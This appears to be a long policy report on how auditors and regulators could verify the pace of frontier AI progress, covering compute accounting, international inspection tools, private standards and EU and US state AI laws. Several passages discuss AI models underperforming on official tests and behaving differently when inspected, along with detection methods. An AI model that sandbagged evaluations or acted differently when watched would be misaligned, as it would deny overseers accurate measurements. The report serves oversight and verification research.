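| Explanation | Training runs and compute logs | Pretraining loss | Scores of unreleased models | Price of a fixed capability | Split of research compute | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pacing | Fewer or later runs, with chips to spare | Flat | Flat | Falls, perhaps more slowly | Moves from capability to safety or customers | Researchers change teams |
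| Shortage | Smaller or later runs, no spare chips | Flat or falling slowly | Nearly flat | Falls | May move to paying customers | Hiring freeze or cuts |
| Diminishing returns | Runs grow as usual | Falls less than forecast, or as forecast with little benefit | Nearly flat | Falls | Stays on capability | Steady or growing |
| Hidden progress | Large runs that match no declared model | Falls in hidden models | Rise | Falls, perhaps only inside the company | Stays on capability | Steady or growing |
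| Tests too easy | Runs grow as usual | Falls | Flat on old tests, rise on harder ones | Falls | Stays on capability | Steady or growing |
| Underperformance on tests | Runs grow as usual | Falls | Flat on official tests, better in ordinary work | May seem to stop falling | Stays on capability | Steady or growing |

The price of a fixed capability is the least useful record here, because it would drop if almost any of the explanations were true. Staffing records will also become less informative as AI agents take over more of the research.

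### Explanations that look alike

Pacing and shortage both result in smaller training runs, flat loss and flat scores. A shift of chips from research to paying customers can also mislead, since a company short of cash has reason to make the same shift. The auditor has to find out whether the company could have done a larger run. A company that is pacing has chips it could have used for one, or has turned down chips it could have afforded, while a company in a shortage has unfilled orders, failed fundraising or a full cluster.

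An auditor with a copy of a developer's earlier schedule could also confirm the dates of a delay. The best public evidence that Anthropic postponed a pretraining run is its share prospectus, which in October already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model from theft. Even the sceptical *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

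An auditor can distinguish a shortage from diminishing returns by checking how many index points the company gained per tenfold increase in effective compute. In the simple model of pace, effective compute grows about 4.9-fold in six months and each tenfold increase adds about 10 points, which gives the expected gain of seven. If the company gained only one point but its effective compute grew only 1.26-fold, the return was normal, which points to a shortage. If effective compute grew 4.9-fold and the gain was still one point, the return fell to about 1.5 points per tenfold increase, which points to diminishing returns.

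Effective compute depends on efficiency, which nobody can observe directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually estimate efficiency from the rise in capability that extra compute doesn't account for. An auditor who did this would be reasoning in a circle. If capability stalled, the efficiency estimate would stall too, so the return on effective compute would look normal and the auditor would mistake diminishing returns for a shortage of effective compute.

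The auditor therefore needs a separate measure of efficiency. One option is to have the company train small models with its current methods and with last year's, and compare how much compute each set takes to reach the same loss. The test should cover several model sizes, because some methods improve efficiency only in large runs.

Good ideas may also be getting harder to find. In that case, the auditor would see a lot of research compute producing few better methods, while the return on effective compute stayed normal. But this can't fully explain a one-point gain, because if training compute had doubled in six months, as in the simple model, the index should have risen by three points even without new methods.

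If spending is normal but scores are flat, the cause could be diminishing returns, tests that are too easy, or a model scoring below its real ability. Pretraining loss can help narrow this down because, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If the loss fell as forecast, the auditor should look for the problem in post-training or in the tests. Harder tests would reveal progress that the old ones missed. To check for underperformance, an evaluator can briefly train the model on the kind of task it fails. A sudden large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability.

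A company could also give evaluators a weaker model than the one its researchers use. *Summary* (2026), a survey of verification methods by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that techniques for identifying the model under test could catch such a swap. But MIRI also warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, so confirming that evaluators have the right model doesn't guarantee a good measurement.

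No single record settles the case, but a combination can narrow it down a good deal:

1. Match the company's chips and computing jobs to its declared projects. A large unexplained amount of compute suggests hidden progress.
2. Give the best internal model harder tests, with and without brief extra training. A much better result points to easy tests or underperformance.
3. Compare any remaining gain with the growth in effective compute. A poor return on normal growth means diminishing returns.
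4. If effective compute barely grew, look at spare chips, finances and the dated plan to separate pacing from shortage.

The explanations can overlap. A company that expects a poor return from an expensive training run can easily decide to cancel it, then describe the decision as restraint. Documents and interviews may reveal the motive, but a regulator interested only in the pace of progress may not need to know it.

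### Accounting for a company's compute

Hidden progress is the hardest explanation to rule out, because an auditor who finds no undeclared models may have looked in the wrong place. The best way to rule it out is to account for something that every hidden project would need. The United Nations briefing *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising candidates, partly because frontier AI requires it.

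*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every pacing scheme depends on such an account, even if its rules never mention compute. Anthropic, for example, has promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. To verify this, an auditor would have to know that none of the company's chips ran the model for that purpose during those 14 days.

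*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed audit design. The company would log the chip type and time for every job and, for research jobs, the owner, code and data. It would convert the hours into a common unit and sort the jobs into serving customers, checking for misuse, capability research, other research and idle time. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capability. An outside auditor would check the result.

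In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't pacing uses 66% of its compute for capability research, and one that is pacing uses 20%. The weak point is how research is classified. They count a project as capability research if it improves capability, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that many cases are borderline. A company could also do capability research on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

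An error of 6% could still hide the training of an entire model. A company with 500,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100 has about 2.2 billion chip-hours in six months. If the error is a share of that total, it comes to about 130 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most Claude models of 2026 needed, takes roughly 70 million. An auditor could use the accounts to rule out a large secret research programme, but not one secret training run. To rule that out, the auditor would also need to read the code, interview staff and test the models staff use.

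Even perfectly accurate accounts need interpretation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that, because of the logarithmic rule, giving up a large share of compute reduces progress less than one might expect. Cutting capability research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute is a 3.3-fold reduction. If its training runs shrank in proportion, the company would lose about five index points under the simple model, or four to five months of progress. Once it had recovered that loss, its models would improve at the old rate, provided its total compute kept growing. A single cut could therefore cause a six-month stall like the one in the example without permanently slowing the pace of progress.

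Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor these figures. Other companies may soon have an auditor who could do the same. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. But this auditor will monitor the safety of models, and the announcement doesn't mention compute or the pace of progress.

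### Checks that rival states might accept

China would have little reason to trust an American auditor, even if American companies may accept one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification that work largely independently, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record a data centre's power use.

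The table combines these layers with other proposals from 2025 and 2026.

| Tool | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Whether staff know of secret work | Available, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| Inspectors inside companies | What a declared company is working on | Available if governments and companies agree |
| Satellite images, chip sales records and intelligence | Roughly how many chips a country has, and where | Available, but small sites may escape |
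| Perimeter checks and cameras at data centres | Whether anyone adds or removes chips | Possible within two years with mostly existing equipment |
| Power sensors and network taps | Whether a site's activity matches its declared work | Mostly designs |
| Sampled re-running of training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Design with unsolved technical problems |
| Verification features inside chips | What each chip has run | Basic security features exist, but not ones that could resist a state |

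Sampled re-running is a spot check of a training run. The company saves copies of the model at regular intervals and registers a digital fingerprint of each, so that it can't alter them later without detection. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next on chips both sides trust, and check whether the results match. If the company had faked 5% of the intervals, re-running 60 of them would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

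This method checks only the work that a company declares. Power sensors could show whether a data centre did more computing than its declared work required. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that mixing older and newer chips makes energy use harder to interpret.

Whistleblower programmes are much closer to being usable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues caution that results depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A project run mainly by AI agents would have fewer people who might talk.

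People disagree about whether an international slowdown has to wait for better technology. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, say it doesn't. They would send American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI companies, with permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, most of which the companies already collect. To look for hidden data centres, the two governments would compare the chips each side declared with the sales records of the few firms that make them.

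The obvious objection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies and departing employees already carry these secrets abroad. Even if they do, a company would still be giving up whatever it had managed to protect. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report to protect its secrets, and would not want Chinese inspectors to read the same material. Still, Choussat and Khoja show that a slowdown can be verified with today's technology if governments accept a great deal of intrusion.

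Better technology would mainly reduce that intrusion. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. Until then, a strict agreement would need cruder methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a country to switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

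### What the Institute for Progress recommends

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, set out how the United States could prepare for these checks. It wants AI companies to publish much of what the auditor in the example would need, including how they divide their compute, how far their internal models exceed their public ones, how their research staff and use of AI are changing, and how much each source of progress adds to effective compute.

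IFP would leave all of this disclosure voluntary and reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management, safety incidents and the rules companies want their models to follow. It thinks worries about commercial secrets are manageable, since most leading developers probably know the general technical facts already, but it accepts that some breakthroughs should stay private. Voluntary disclosure would help researchers track progress at honest companies, but it would do little to reveal hidden progress, because a company with a secret model could publish everything else.

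IFP says the verification technologies are immature and that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to build and test them. The consortium would give researchers access to AI hardware, which is hard to get now that a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million. It would also build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

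IFP's most useful idea is a contest in which teams would run real AI jobs on small clusters and make mock agreements with one another about how to use the clusters. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. A verification tool that still worked in this contest would deserve more trust than one that had only worked for its inventors.

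IFP also wants intelligence agencies to track where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips. It warns that without progress on verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because a complete stop is easier to check than a limit on particular kinds of research.

### Can efficiency research escape the monitors?

All this monitoring is designed to detect large amounts of computing power, but some of the research that improves AI needs very little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. Half of them would have been possible with eight H100 chips or fewer. Renting eight H100s at $2 an hour each costs less than $12,000 a month, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

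This is a strong objection to caps on compute, which Barnett thinks are unlikely to slow such research dramatically by themselves. Suppose the company in the example stops training large models but keeps improving its methods at the usual rate of 6-fold a year. After six months it has a 2.4-fold gain in efficiency that none of its models use. That gain would add about four index points as soon as the company trained again. Lifland calls this unused gain a "software overhang". An auditor who looked only at training runs would certify a slowdown while the overhang grew, which is another reason to measure efficiency separately.

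One reply is that half of the improvements may account for less than half of the progress, since the most valuable ones tend to need large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the apparent progress in methods came from steadily larger training budgets. Barnett found that the compute used to develop the more demanding improvements doubled every year, which would make these improvements easier to detect over time.

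Researchers also need large experiments to test their ideas, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. They then need a large cluster to build a frontier model. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code of every training run on monitored clusters for previously unknown methods. Someone could still invent a method in secret, but would struggle to use it at full scale without revealing it.

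These replies depend on future research resembling past research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers facing a long-term limit on compute might develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past methods may have favoured large scale partly because their developers had plenty of chips. The replies are therefore persuasive for the next year or two, but less so for a limit that lasts much longer.

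Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI becomes able to do research by itself before countries reach an agreement. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but no human experts whom inspectors could notice or interview. Inspectors could look for its effects by testing new models and investigating any whose abilities exceed what their declared compute and methods can explain. Scher doesn't treat such a result as proof, because nobody can predict capability accurately from inputs and models may recognise the tests. The method also fails if inspectors never get to test the secret project's models.

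## How voluntary tests and standards become binding

Most of the checks described so far depend on companies agreeing to them. METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Companies in other industries could also refuse private tests and standards at first, until governments, courts or customers made refusal expensive or illegal.

### Laws that rely on a private standard

A standard is a written, agreed specification of how to do or measure something. The most direct way to make one binding is to cite it in a law, which US agencies call incorporation by reference. The agency issues a rule that names a published document without reprinting it, and the document becomes binding as part of that rule (Bremer, 2022). The agency must summarise the document, file a copy with the Office of the Federal Register and ask that office for approval (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018).

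Congress let agencies incorporate outside standards by reference to keep the official record short, according to the Office of the Federal Register. The public usually has to get the text from the organisation that wrote it, which may charge for a copy. A bigger problem for a fast-moving technology is that 1 CFR Part 51 limits approval to one edition of a standard. If a regulator cited an AI benchmark in January and the best models had saturated it by December, companies would still have to run the old test until the agency changed its rule.

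The European Union more often rewards companies for following a standard than requires them to follow it. The European Commission asks Europe's standards organisations to write a standard covering certain requirements of a law. According to the National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications*, the Commission monitors the drafting and then publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a product built to the standard meets those requirements.

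The European Commission points out that companies may choose another technical solution, but they then have to show that it complies. Following the standard is usually easier, so a voluntary document can shape most products on the market. However, KAN's *Presumption of conformity* warns that even a published standard may not cover everything the law requires, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) lets a member state or the European Parliament object to a standard. The EU's AI law uses this system, which has recently faced delays.

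Both methods give power to whoever writes the standard. Mueller (2026) argues that private standards draw on more expertise and adapt faster than traditional regulation, and that good design and government support can manage the risk of industry capture. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, are more worried about capture, citing research that found industry groups sent 60% to 65% of the responses to draft accounting rules.

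Hadfield and Clark accept that engineers can settle some questions. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, wrote safety standards for steam boilers, which had been exploding on riverboats. Everyone wanted the explosions to stop, so the public had little reason to demand a vote. How much discrimination or danger to accept from an AI system is a political question, which Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should answer. By the same reasoning, engineers could decide how to count training compute, but elected governments should decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable.

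### Promises, purchases and lawsuits

A company can bind itself by publishing a promise. If it tells customers that outsiders test every model before release, and they don't, a consumer-protection agency such as the US Federal Trade Commission can treat the statement as deceptive. These cases often end in a settlement that formally orders the company to do what it promised, sometimes with regular outside audits. Breaking the order can lead to fines. The agency doesn't need an AI law to do this, but it can hold a company only to what the company said, which gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

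Governments can also spread a standard by requiring it in their contracts. Suppliers adopt it to win the business and may then sell the same version to everyone. This works only on suppliers who need the government's money. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes a 2024 bill that would have stopped state purchases of automated decision systems until officials had adopted a purchasing standard. The governor vetoed the bill, partly because it would have delayed existing projects.

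Courts can give a voluntary standard force when someone gets hurt and sues a company for negligence. The court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and lawyers on either side can point to a standard that careful companies follow. Once judges accept such evidence, ignoring the standard becomes risky for every company in the industry.

Lawmakers can decide how much a certificate counts in court. If it is only evidence, the court weighs it with the other evidence. If it creates a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes the company was careful until the victim produces evidence that it wasn't. If it is a complete defence, the victim loses even with good evidence of negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to a complete defence in a bill on certifying AI. With such a defence, a fleet operator could notice a serious fault in certified self-driving software,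 keep its cars on the road and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed. The bill's author agreed to a rebuttable presumption instead.

Insurers can act before anyone sues by charging more to companies that ignore a standard, or by refusing to cover them. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) lists pricing risk as one way markets can govern AI without new regulation. But insurers set prices using past losses, and they have no such data for AI catastrophes because none has happened.

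### Licensed auditors and emergency powers

A government can also require companies to hire a private auditor that it has licensed. The government sets the qualifications, inspects the auditors' work and withdraws licences from those who do it badly. Financial audit works this way, and some American states have considered similar arrangements for AI.

Emergency powers can have lasting effects even if nobody plans them. In a crisis, officials use a temporary or very general power to impose a check. Companies hire people and set up procedures to comply, which makes the power easier and less controversial to use again. Eventually the legislature writes the practice into law, or officials simply keep doing it. The Trump administration's restrictions on individual frontier models in the summer of 2026 could develop this way.

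Congress can also pass permanent laws at emergency speed. In July 2002, within months of the collapse of the energy company Enron, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The business groups and accountants who might have objected had lost their credibility. In *Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) criticises Congress for ignoring research that contradicted the Act's corporate governance rules, and proposes making those rules optional.

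### Five cases from other industries

The Act also changed who checks financial auditors, one of five cases that show what can happen when private checks gain official weight.

| Case | Who paid the checker | Who checked the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit before 2002 | The audited company | Other audit firms, under a private oversight board |
| Underwriters Laboratories | The manufacturer | At first the insurers who relied on its tests, later also a federal agency |
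| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, whose own employees did some of the checking | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | Usually the company selling the debt | Almost nobody |
| PIP breast implants | The manufacturer | National authorities |

In all five, the company under scrutiny paid, so payment alone can't explain why some checks failed worse than others.

**Financial audit.** US law has required public companies to hire independent auditors since the 1930s. Until 2002 the auditors largely regulated themselves. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* describes a private board, set up in 1977, that ran a programme in which audit firms reviewed one another's work. Meanwhile, the big firms sold their clients more consulting, and audit work fell from 70% of their revenue in 1977 to 30% in 2000. This made it costly to upset a client. From 1997 to 2002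 about one public company in ten had to correct its published accounts.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Only two of its five members may be accountants. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the board gets most of its money from a compulsory levy on public companies, so no single client can withdraw its funding.

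The number of corrected accounts fell from 1,795 in 2006 to 674 in 2009, according to the PCAOB's *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group*. The speaker, a board member who had worked on the Act in the Senate, attributes the fall to the reforms. But the 2006 peak came four years after the Act, perhaps because stricter auditors were finding old mistakes, so the fall probably overstates the improvement.

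The safeguards have weakened since. The SEC (2026), the securities regulator that oversees the board, cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%. In June, Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* that the board wanted to stop requiring the largest auditors to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. The board's chair also plans for inspectors to look less at individual audits and more at firms' control systems, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. The SEC has partly compensated by forming its own group to pursue bad auditors, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*.

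Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical products for fire risk in the 1890s, with support from insurers who would have to pay for the fires. Brundage and colleagues use UL to show that companies will pay for certification voluntarily if customers avoid uncertified products. Building codes and workplace safety rules later required certified equipment, and the federal workplace safety agency now decides which laboratories may certify it. One of UL's mistakes was approving aluminium house wiring whose connections could overheat. It tightened its requirements in the early 1970s after fires.

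The FAA lets manufacturers do part of the work of certifying their own aircraft, which critics quoted by Good Morning America call a conflict of interest. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed repeated failures by both Boeing and the FAA. The aircraft had met the official requirements, but the committee's chairman called it "compliant and not safe". Hadfield and Clark add that the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had reported several times before the crashes. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on the agency's behalf.

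**Credit ratings.** Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Regulators wrote these ratings into rules on what banks and other investors could hold, so the agencies in effect decided which investments were safe enough. Before 2008 they gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the law deliberately protected the agencies from liability for their errors and that no government body formally oversaw the ratings. In 2010 Congress created an office to inspect the agencies and told regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but borrowers still usually pay for their own ratings.

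In Europe, private companies called notified bodies check many medical devices before sale. The French breast implant manufacturer PIP appointed one, TÜV Rheinland, to audit its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone. A German patient sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

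In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies, which audit medical device makers, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if they saw evidence of a problem, and national law would decide whether they owed patients compensation. An auditor could therefore follow the rules and still miss a fraud that checking invoices might have revealed. The EU's newer medical device law requires surprise visits at least once every five years.

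### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark want to use licensed private regulators much more widely, but under closer government control than in these cases. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would regulate. They call the proposal regulatory markets, and it has five steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle.
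2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, develop methods for achieving it.
3. The government licenses the regulators whose methods work.
4. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, which can set requirements, monitor the company and impose fines. The company may switch to another.
5. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

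Their example for frontier AI is the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. By a fixed date, each developer would have to hire a licensed company to attack its models and look for ways around their safeguards. A government panel of experts would license only testers whose methods gave high confidence that such attacks would fail.

Hadfield and Clark hope that paying customers would attract investors and engineers to regulation, just as AI has attracted them. Governments would still control the goals. Several countries could also license the same regulator while setting different targets, which would spare companies some duplicate checks without requiring a treaty.

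Private regulators might win customers by being lenient, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted such a race to the bottom among AI certifiers. Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because a lenient regulator would lose its licence. Their argument is persuasive where the government can count accidents, but much less so for biological weapons, because a lenient regulator and a strict one could both go years without a disaster.

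The frontier may also have too few companies to support competing regulators. Hadfield and Clark concede that an industry of two or three companies could hardly do so. If three regulators equally split the six companies that signed the September accord, each would have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. Hadfield and Clark also expect governments to find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, but that advantage disappears with only six companies.

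In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) conclude that governments would still need their own technical experts. They modelled how companies and private regulators would respond to different incentives. In their model, companies see how thorough their regulator is before deciding how careful to be.

Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator $1 million more per company than careless testing, and the government pays a $3 million bounty for each unsafe company caught. Companies behave safely when their regulator is thorough, so a thorough regulator spends the extra $1 million per company and earns no bounties. A careless regulator also catches nobody but saves that money, so regulators become careless and companies start taking risks again.

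Bova and colleagues recommend paying all regulators except those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of $3 million, a thorough regulator keeps $2 million after costs. A careless one keeps the full $3 million unless the government discovers what it missed. Thorough testing is therefore more profitable only if the government discovers more than a third of these failures. In the model, regulatory markets still did better than direct government regulation at reducing risk without slowing harmless work, but only if the government could check the regulators' work.

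### When a voluntary practice hardens well

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) had several early advantages that frontier AI evaluators lack. Electrical fires happened often enough to be counted, everyone wanted to prevent them, and the insurers who backed the tests lost money if the tests were poor. Credit rating agencies had almost the opposite incentives, since they earned a fee for each rating and the law protected them if it was wrong. An AI certificate that gave its holder legal immunity would recreate part of that problem.

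If disasters are too rare to count, a regulator has to judge a company's methods instead of its results. The 737 MAX and PIP cases show how badly this can fail when checkers stay within a fixed procedure. A binding rule for AI audits should therefore let auditors make surprise visits, choose their own tests and ask for records the company didn't offer. Boiler inspectors would have had little use for these powers, but AI auditors need them because some AI models, unlike boilers, behave differently when they are being inspected.

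The overseer also needs money and expertise that last after the public loses interest. The FAA had legal authority over Boeing but too few resources to use it properly, and the PCAOB's budget is shrinking more than 20 years after Enron. A compulsory levy protects an overseer from individual companies, but not from a government that reduces the levy.

A government that makes a test binding too early may be stuck with a bad one, especially if changing it requires a new rule, but a government that waits for a disaster has to write the rules in a hurry. The PCAOB speaker argues that Congress could act quickly in 2002 because it had held hearings on auditing over the previous 25 years. Voluntary AI audits could prepare governments in a similar way if evaluators publish what went wrong in the audits as well as what they found.

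## Laws in Europe and the US states that rely on evaluation

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that make frontier developers assess severe risks and disclose something about the results. The EU's AI Act gives its regulator the strongest powers, including the right to test models itself. Only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028.

### What the EU AI Act requires

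The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and that the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Once a developer knows a model will reach the threshold, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, though it can argue that the model isn't that capable. The three state laws start at 10^26 FLOP, so the EU's rules can cover models the American ones miss. The 10^25 threshold may change, since the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as under review.

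Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties also apply to models that anyone can download. However, the Act doesn't require outsiders to do the testing.

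The duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. The Commission says this includes some models used internally, such as those that run processes essential to a service for customers. It is less clear whether the duties cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is often how the most capable models are used for months. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

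### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. If it prefers another method, it has to persuade the Commission that the method is adequate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign the Code.

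Under that chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's chains of thought, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, far more access than most outside testers have had.

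A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first exception makes sense for small updates. The second is more worrying because good evaluators are scarce, and fewer will work for a company that offers poor terms. The Commission would have to decide whether such a company had made a reasonable effort.

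Signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a risk. A company therefore can't keep using a saturated benchmark just because it was good enough last year, as it might under a law that cites a fixed edition of a standard. The drawback is that the company and the regulator may disagree about what the state of the art is.

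Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code calls for them to publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission could not punish developers until August 2, 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, under the European Commission's *Article 91*. If that isn't enough, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code. The AI Office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

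The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. An organisation like METR could then work for the regulator instead of for the company, and the company would no longer decide who tests its models or what they examine.

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

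Staffing is a weakness. The office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also call on the scientific panel of 60 outside experts, but they are advisers, not full-time inspectors.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a separate set about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.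 The Commission didn't name the recipients of that set, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

In November the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again about their recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

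These are sensible questions, but the companies answer them themselves. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups, which pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including figures for compute and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

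Fining an American developer would be politically risky. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened retaliation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had asked the Commission to use its new powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. Four months in, the only known enforcement against frontier developers has been requests for information.

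### Europe's late standards

In July, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed another part of the AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. These rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

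The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write harmonised standards for high-risk systems. These standards would carry the usual presumption of conformity. The organisations missed their deadlines, so companies faced legal duties without the standards meant to explain how to meet them.

The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule because they relied on the Code, which independent experts drafted in about ten months under the AI Office's supervision. Under the Act, developers can use the Code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard exists. So far, the Code has worked better for this fast-changing technology than the system of harmonised standards meant to replace it.

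### California and New York chose disclosure

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required some AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

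Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. A draft from that summer would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators took them out before the final vote. The law has applied since January 2026, with the main duties falling on developers that train a model above 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
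- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model;
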